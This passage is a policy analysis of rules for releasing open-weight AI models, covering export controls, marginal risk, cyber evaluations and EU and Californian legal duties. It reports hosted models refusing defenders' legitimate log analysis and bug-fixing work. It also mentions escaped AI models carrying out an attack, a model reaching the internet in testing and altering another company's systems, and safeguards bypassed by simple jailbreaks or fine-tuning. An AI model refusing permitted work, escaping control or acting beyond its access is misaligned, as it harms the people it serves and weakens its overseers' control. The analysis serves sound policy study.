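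The bigger difficulty is that a public website serves the whole world, so a licence to export weights to every country is in practice a licence to publish them. Refusing that licence would keep the weights from Americans too. The developer could offer them only to verified Americans, but one of them could pass a copy abroad. An export control on first publication would therefore in effect require a licence to publish domestically, which raises free-speech problems. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

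Such a licence requirement would at least apply to a known developer that could comply. But other governments might not adopt it, since the control lists that the United States agrees with its partners exclude public-domain software. Refusing a licence would also achieve little if an equivalent model was already available from abroad.

The government may not need a formal rule to influence a release. On June 2, 2026, the White House set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, which *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) describes as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Later that month, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government had still not published its framework for these reviews by mid-October, and it was unclear which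 models the framework covered. The threat is also weaker for open weights. Commerce can interrupt a company's hosted service at any time, but a letter cannot stop people from using weights that a developer has already published.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft export control list of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The US Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, by contrast, restricted foreigners' access to hosted models.

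The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, much as the American exclusion does, so copies of GLM-5.2 would stay outside the controls. But the draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that developers might need a licence to publish some new models. The ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims and said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

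How much this would restrict open-weight releases depends on which models the final list covers and how often officials refuse a licence. An easy procedure might require little more than a notice, like the email that American publishers of encryption code once sent. A strict procedure could keep a frontier model private. Because Chinese companies publish several of the most capable open-weight models, it might affect what Americans can download more than any BIS rule could.

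## How far does the comparison with encryption hold for AI models?

Opponents of restrictions on open-weight models often cite the encryption dispute as a precedent. *America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, argues that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen to use the Clipper chip, so it would have weakened only law-abiding people. Coin Center expects the same effect from safety rules that limit which AI models defenders can use but not which ones attackers can use.

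The comparison with encryption holds in some respects. But a frontier model costs far more than a cipher to make and run, can be used to attack as well as protect, and has abilities that are harder to predict.

### Where the comparison holds

Weights, like encryption code, are files that people can copy perfectly and nobody can take back. Equivalent products also exist abroad. The evidence for this is better than it was in the 1990s because governments can now test a foreign model themselves, while the earlier surveys relied heavily on manufacturers' brochures.

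In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it outperformed GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, but fell well short of the best closed models. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never made the target run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, whereas the leading closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

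Foreign encryption products in the 1990s were mostly substitutes for American ones, whereas Chinese developers now lead in open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general capability. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among open-weight models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind it.

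The comparison also holds in that restrictions can affect defenders first. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the July 2026 attack, hosted models refused, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), using GLM-5.2 also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. The incident shows that a safeguard can stop a defender, but it provides no evidence about which models criminals use, because the attackers were OpenAI's escaped models.

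Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than Coin Center. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders fuller access, though that would not help a company that can't send its data to an outside provider.

### Who can make one

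In the 1990s a single programmer could write a strong encryption program, as Phil Zimmermann did, but training a frontier AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, raised this difference in a debate with Coin Center, which replied that the internet also needed vast investment and its core protocols still stayed open. That reasonably answers the worry that nobody will pay to develop open models, but high costs matter to a regulator because they keep developers few and easy to identify. By one count that Hedlin cites, the United States produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, China 35, and France and the United Kingdom one each.

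Defenders of the comparison can reply that only one developer needs to publish its weights. After testing Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. Distillation may also make it cheaper to catch up. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

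A government can draw up a fairly complete list of the organisations able to train a frontier model, which was never possible for people able to write a cipher. But many of those organisations are outside its jurisdiction. The comparison with encryption holds much better for people who modify a published model, since that takes little money and can be done anywhere.

### The hardware needed to run it

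Any personal computer of the 1990s could encrypt an email, but a home computer today has far too little memory to hold Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026), which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each.

But attackers can cheaply rent computing power they don't own. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. These runs did not all get equally far, but the open-weight models were also cheaper on short tasks that both they and comparable closed models reliably solved.

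In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave GLM-5.3 the harder task of studying security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and produced a working attack with about $1,000 of computing, which a criminal gang could afford.

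Hardware still gives regulators a point of control over AI models that they never had over encryption, because cloud companies know who rents their machines. This helps only with models too large for private machines, and smaller models keep improving.

### Protection and attack

Encryption mainly protects its users. Criminals can also hide behind it, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files. But the gangs first have to break into the victim's computer by some other means, and an AI model can help them do that.

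Attackers are already using open-weight models for this. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using frameworks that direct a model through the steps of an attack. Many of these frameworks were originally meant for authorised security testing. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the frameworks' wide availability, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

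The NCSC reported that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, that the frameworks were easy to detect, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It did not estimate how many attackers used open-weight models and how many bought illicit access to closed ones.

The same abilities help defenders find and repair flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026). He credited AI in general, so this isn't specifically evidence for open weights. Among advocates of open models, David Sacks pointed to 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the task (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, and that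 open models running locally may be the only affordable way to detect phishing or review logs on that scale.

Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had by then been issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported such a rise two months later, which fits Chismon's argument, though a few months of attacks are weak evidence about the long run. Supporters of strong encryption in the 1990s could say that it made most users safer, but supporters of open-weight models can't yet say this as confidently about a model that is good at hacking.

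### Marginal risk

An attack that uses an open-weight model might have happened without it, so analysts try to estimate a release's marginal risk. This is the difference between the harm they expect if the developer publishes the model and the harm they expect if it doesn't. The second forecast has to account for everything else attackers could use, including older open-weight models, resold access to closed ones, ordinary hacking tools and their own skill.

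Kimi K3 shows how much the baseline matters. Without it, an attacker could have used GLM-5.2, so K3 added 8 percentage points on the Chrome benchmark to what was freely available, not 32. Some closed models scored much higher, but they belong in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past their safeguards or find an illegal reseller.

The NCSC's findings can support either a low or a high estimate of the marginal harm from open-weight models. If the attacks exploit old weaknesses and good practice stops them, these models have not given attackers a new method. But the NCSC also found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A gang that could once probe only ten companies may now probe a thousand, and the extra victims are marginal harm even if the methods are all familiar.

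Assessing releases one at a time has a further weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each raise expected harm by 5 per cent, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but total expected harm rises by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A developer deciding about one model can reasonably ask what that model adds, but a legislature is deciding about a whole series of releases, so it should compare a world with all of them to a world without them.

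The benefits of a release should also be judged by what it adds to the models already available. Once Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2, a slightly better open-weight model would have added only a little to its defences.

### What tests can predict

Anyone who knew an encryption program's key length and the speed of an attacker's machine could calculate how long its keys would resist attack, provided the cipher had no hidden flaw. No similar formula exists for what an AI model can do, so evaluators have to test the model on tasks and generalise from the results.

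How far DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, trails closed models varies with the task. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. On AISI's short hacking tasks, which test one skill at a time, it matched a closed model released five months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not the best of its time.

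Tests can also understate or overstate the danger. AISI said its setup probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to get the best out of them. People can build better attack frameworks around a model long after its release. But AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 completed that attack once in ten attempts, which means it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network on its own, given a way in, but doesn't show that it could break into a bank.

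Tests are still useful despite these uncertainties. UK AISI and CAISI ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the leading closed models on both the Chrome benchmark and the simulated attack, and published the result four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Such tests are precise enough to detect a large jump in ability, but not to decide close cases.

### How long withholding a model helps

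A rule that stops a developer from publishing a model's weights keeps that level of capability from the public only until someone not bound by the rule publishes an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. The benefit lasts from the day the developer would have published until that day, so there is no benefit if an equivalent model is already available.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The two ends of that range come from different tests. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

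The table starts from December 1, 2026, when, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. It assumes that the developer of one model wanted to publish that model's weights that day and a rule prevented it. The table also shows what happens if the rule somehow binds the first open-weight developer to catch up, while a second, one month behind, remains free to publish.

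| Gap between closed and open models | First open developer publishes | Benefit of the rule | Second open developer publishes | Benefit if the rule also binds the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | April 1, 2027 | 121 days | May 1, 2027 | 151 days |
| Seven months | July 1, 2027 | 212 days | August 1, 2027 | 243 days |

Binding the first open developer causes a delay only until the next developer catches up. If companies are a month apart, that delay is one month. A government has to restrain five companies to gain five months, and a sixth can then end the delay.

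Amazon's Ergo shows how small the benefit of restricting a release can be. Amazon published the weights on December 1, 2026, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available since November 4 with a higher score on Raschka's general index. An American rule that kept Ergo private would not have kept a higher-scoring model from the public, though Ergo might still be better than Kimi at some dangerous task.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is uncertain. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and placed GLM-5.3 further behind than AISI had placed GLM-5.2 on short tasks. AISI's earlier tests had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap may have narrowed, but the evidence shows no steady trend. For general capability, Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, and Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64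 days behind when its weights came out. All these estimates count from the public release of closed models, so the true lead is longer if laboratories reached the same level earlier in private.

AISI also warned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight developers would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 too could build complete attacks on its own, which suggests that open-weight developers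 can match the jump. They also got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques.

Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. GLM-5.3 also may not have been as good as Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The head start was a matter of months whether or not GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview.

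Defenders can do a lot in four months, but after they find a flaw, the software maker still has to write a fix and users have to install it. The Firefox experiment shows that an attacker can exploit the time between those two steps. A delay is therefore most useful when defenders have the withheld model and can act quickly on the flaws they find with it. It is much less useful if they have no access to the model. A delay also forces companies that need to run a model privately to wait.

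A rule that delayed every new open-weight release could keep open-weight models several months behind closed ones indefinitely. They are already that far behind because the leading American developers choose to keep their best models closed, so the rule would change something only if one of them wanted to publish its best model.

The encryption controls delayed the spread of strong encryption by several years because most buyers relied on products from a few American companies. An open-weight model can spread without the makers of popular software, since it needs only one publisher and a hosting site. A rule that binds developers in only one country would therefore probably delay the spread by months at most.

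### What reaches developers abroad

To gain more time, a government would have to influence developers in other countries, above all China. Chinese law already regulates Chinese developers, but mostly for other purposes. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China to keep prohibited content out of their models' answers. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they don't require a company to test a model's hacking ability before posting its weights for foreigners to download, although the draft export controls of October 2026 could add a requirement for some models.

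Washington has put more pressure on the companies than on their models. BIS added Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025, and SiliconANGLE reported that the Commerce Department considered listing several other Chinese laboratories that year. Zhipu still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Americans could still download them. In July 2026, officials threatened Moonshot with sanctions over distillation, but by September, according to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

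A government has more power over commercial use at home. Stout describes two available tools, a ban on government purchases and a Commerce Department order against a foreign technology supplier, like the one that barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. A similar order could stop American cloud companies from selling access to a Chinese model. A government could also let businesses use a foreign model only if its developer had met certain safety duties. The European Union's duties on providers work partly this way.

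Market-access conditions like these would matter to Moonshot and Z.ai, which also sell hosted access to their models, but much less to a developer with no foreign customers. Attackers could still download the model, while a company in Hugging Face's position might lose a tool it needed. Such conditions would therefore protect customers from an unsafe product better than they would prevent misuse.

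Hedlin would use government spending to attract users to safer models instead. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety, paying only on delivery. Agencies that need models they can customise and host themselves would also favour secure American ones. This could make careful developers more competitive, and Chinese companies might copy their safeguards to keep customers. But someone looking for a model to misuse would still choose the one with the fewest safeguards.

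Once a model's weights are public, governments can test it without the developer's cooperation. The results show buyers which models are unsafe and give defenders some warning. For example, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But neither agency can delay a Chinese company's release.

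Only an agreement between governments could do that. The existing Wassenaar Arrangement does not, because its control lists exclude public-domain software and China is not a member. Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate from a better position if it also had frontier open-weight models, since both sides would then accept comparable limits and China would have less reason to suspect the United States of trying to cripple its industry. He also suggests sharing new safety methods with China, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

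The high cost of training makes an agreement to delay publishing model weights more plausible than a similar agreement was for encryption. No treaty could have covered everyone able to write a cipher, but most AI developers near the frontier are in two countries. The agreement would have to include every capable developer, however, because any one left out could end the delay for everyone by publishing its weights.

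## What can be required of a developer before release?

Legislators can require the most of a developer before it publishes a model's weights, because it still holds every copy then. Enacted and proposed duties range from publishing a safety plan to getting permission for the release. The European Union and California have enacted several of the lighter duties, but neither requires official approval for a release.

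### Which models the laws cover

Both laws use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which developers have the most obligations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic), unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. Legislators kept this threshold when they amended the act in July 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

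Engineers can estimate the computation before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process any one token, which in many large models are a small fraction of the total. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. With the same amount of text, a developer would reach the European threshold at 111 billion active parameters and the Californian one at 1.1 trillion.

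Some prominent open-weight models fall well below both thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, uses all its weights for every token and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold but below California's. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but its training compute depends on how many are active at once and how many tokens it was trained on. If Moonshot used 15 trillion tokens, the model would cross the European threshold only if more than about 4 per cent of its parameters were active at once. The formula leaves out later training, but SB 53 expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a model just under California's threshold by this estimate could be over it in law.

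When a law's threshold is based on computation, a developer can tell early whether the law will apply, but an efficient developer can build a very capable model without reaching the threshold. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. SB 53 relies on computation alone. The California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and left them for future legislation.

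Both laws largely exempt people who modify someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only by using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the 9 × 10²⁴ model, that would be 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than anyone needs to remove its refusals. SB 53 covers only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass its threshold. The pre-release duties therefore fall almost entirely on the original developer, who has to anticipate what modifiers will do.

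### Safety frameworks and public reports

The lightest duty is to publish a plan. SB 53 requires one from any "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model above the threshold and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The plan, called a frontier AI framework, must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, responds to the danger, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights.

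The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys each new model. SB 53 defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, so posting weights online counts as deployment. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact them. Large companies must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

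A developer can easily meet these requirements before an open release, and officials can check that it has. Their effect on harm is less certain, because each company sets its own standard. SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk above which a company must keep a model private. It does require companies to follow their own frameworks, so a company that had promised to withhold weights above a certain danger level would break the law by publishing them. But the company could change its framework first, and it would have 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it, by which time thousands of people might have downloaded the weights.

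SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also fits open-weight models imperfectly. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which criminals closely directed the model might fall outside the definition, however large the damage. The definition is stricter about information. A developer can disregard a model's answers if people could find the information elsewhere in similar form, but another AI model of this kind doesn't count as a source. The developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer because an older open-weight model already gives it, although a marginal-risk analysis would allow that.

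New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar framework and disclosure duties from January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law.

### The European exemption for open-source models

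The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. It doesn't have to publish the training data, so a model that is only open-weight can qualify. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* points out that a licence fails the test if it forbids commercial use or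 requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a further licence.

The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open-source models support research and are transparent by nature. The transparency argument is only partly convincing for safety, because publishing weights lets outsiders investigate a model but doesn't mean anyone has. The exemption also makes some foreign developers harder for the regulator to reach. For example, a Chinese company that releases a model below the threshold under a free licence need not have anyone in Europe to respond to the regulator.

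A provider loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk. It must then meet all the ordinary duties and four more: testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The table applies the two laws to three imaginary models that a large company publishes under a free licence, assuming that the Commission has not designated the smallest as posing systemic risk or exempted the other two.

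| Training computation | Main duties under the AI Act | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁴ operations | Copyright policy and training summary | None |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations | The same as for 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Safety framework, transparency report and incident reports |

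Neither law requires a company with the smallest of these models to address what the model could help someone do. That is a large gap if developers can reach dangerous capabilities with this much computation, and DeepSeek-V3 was a leading model trained with about a third as much.

The July 2026 amendments postponed rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but did not close the gap or weaken the duties on larger models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, confirms that the duties on general-purpose models continued to apply.

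### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The provider can argue in the notice that the model is still not dangerous enough to count, and the Commission decides. This notice can arrive while the model is still in training, whereas American publishers of encryption code did not have to email officials until publication, when officials could do little with the information.

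Providers can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act. A provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the Code's chapter on safety and security (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. All three have published open-weight models.

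Suppose a company that has signed the Code realises on March 1 that its next model, with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, will need 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. It must notify the Commission by March 15. If this is its first such model, it must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of the notice, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give a full copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

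Before publishing the weights, the company must test the model, decide whether its risks are acceptable and write a report for the AI Office. The report must justify the decision and state what could make the justification fail. It must also include the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves. The company must protect the weights from theft until it publishes them.

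The Code allows a release only if the risks are acceptable, but the company chooses the criteria. The company must define measurable levels of capability and leave a safety margin for mistakes, including the possibility that someone will disable the model's safeguards. The Code lists the release strategy as a source of risk, so a company can't assess a model for hosted use and then publish the weights. This is stricter than SB 53, though a company with lenient criteria could still conclude that the risks are acceptable. Companies don't have to wait for the AI Office to agree before they release a model.

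### Testing what others could make of the model

When testing a hosted model, a developer can consider the filters and account checks between the model and its users. Someone who downloads the weights faces neither, and can also alter the model. They can remove its refusals, which reveals abilities it already had, and they can train it on specialised material or connect it to better tools, which may add new ones. A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish will miss both kinds of ability.

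The Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must test how well its safeguards withstand fine-tuning, and should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testers still need to decide which attackers to imitate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that they specify this beforehand, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test that imitates one hobbyist working for a weekend would provide little evidence of what a well-funded team could do in a year. Open-weight developers have to consider both, because either can download the model.

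OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make the larger model more dangerous. They trained one version, with access to a web browser, on biology tasks relevant to creating a threat, and another on hacking exercises in which the model could write and run code. They compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's best hosted models, and with other open-weight models.

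The altered versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, which itself fell short of "high" capability in biology and hacking under OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models but would not advance them substantially, and it published the weights. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind o3, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

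The design was much more informative than a test of the model's refusals. But the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and close their accounts. A slightly weaker model without those controls could be more dangerous than o3. The comparison with other open-weight models is better evidence about marginal risk, though it can justify a long series of releases that each add a little risk. OpenAI also judged its own product against its own threshold, as Thinking Machines did when it fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests.

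Even a thorough test leaves doubt about whether a model is safe. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites both statements.

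Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set lower capability thresholds for taking precautions, since they can't tighten the safeguards later. A law could apply this principle by letting a company host a model with a given capability score but not publish its weights. This would treat open-weight developers worse for the same capability, and they would object, but a hosted model is easier to control.

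### Outside evaluators

A company that tests its own model has an interest in a good result, so the Code also requires it to have independent evaluators test most models with systemic risk. The company must give them adequate computing power and enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days). If it searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators, it may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. SB 53 requires large companies only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

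Under the Code, a company can also skip outside testing if its model is about as safe as an earlier "reference model" and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model, including having its weights if another developer made it. A European company therefore couldn't skip outside testing by citing a Chinese model with similar scores released after the Code came out, unless the Chinese developer had completed the full risk assessment. This makes it harder for a careless release to lower the standard for later models.

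Open weights make outside testing easier, because researchers don't need the developer's permission to study a model they can download. Tse and colleagues list a larger pool of evaluators as one benefit of openness. But a flaw that researchers find after publication can't delay the release. A developer could get this benefit before release by giving evaluators the weights in confidence.

In the United States, federal officials considered mandatory testing for open-weight models before any state enacted its law. A 2024 report by the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers made the weights widely available. The voluntary review that the White House set up in 2026 apparently excludes open-weight models. Park reported in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from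 federal security review* that officials briefed companies on August 4 about a plan for developers of closed models to give CAISI early access for 30 days.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that exempting open-weight models from the review makes no sense. During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that version should need less testing. This is a good argument because the danger arose during a test, without anyone removing a safeguard.

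Critics of such testing say it is pointless because bad actors will strip out whatever safeguards the reviewers approve. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat a closed model's safeguards too, by fine-tuning it or distilling its abilities into another model. But the company hosting a closed model may notice and cut them off, which weakens this reply. Reviewers could answer the critics better by testing the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

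### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission gained its power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

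The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice". The AI Office had already held such talks for a year and intended to use its formal powers only if talks were not enough. Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The timing of these powers matters more when a model is open-weight. If the Commission learns from a notice that a company is training a dangerous model, it can ask for access and press for changes while the company still has the only copies. Once the weights are public, an order to withdraw the model can't remove the copies people have downloaded. A fine would still hurt a company with large sales, but it would have much less effect on one that gives its models away and earns little. The act allows the Commission to intervene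 early, but it doesn't require the company to delay publication while officials investigate.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also learn about a model by hosting it before publishing the weights. The Code lists this among its examples of safety measures, along with limiting early access to vetted users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers open a model step by step, and only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. Thinking Machines has proposed much the same. SmarterX, an AI education company, describes the Thinking Machines plan as starting with a monitored API and widening access as the evidence allows.

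During the hosted stage, the developer can still monitor use or withdraw the model, and security teams can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. Z.AI did some of this voluntarily with GLM-5.3. A law could require a minimum period of hosted access, say 60 days, before a developer publishes the weights of a model above a given capability level.

Users who reach a model through an API can't freely retrain it, so sixty days of hosted access without incident would provide little evidence of what a skilled team could do with the weights. Staged release therefore can't replace tests on modified versions. Staged release also needs a rule about what evidence would stop the next stage, because otherwise the developer could see serious misuse for two months and still publish the weights.

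Critics object to the delay. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness lets more teams find and fix vulnerabilities. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* also opposes holding open models back, but concedes that a frontier model may pose unfamiliar risks and may be impossible to withdraw once those risks become clear.

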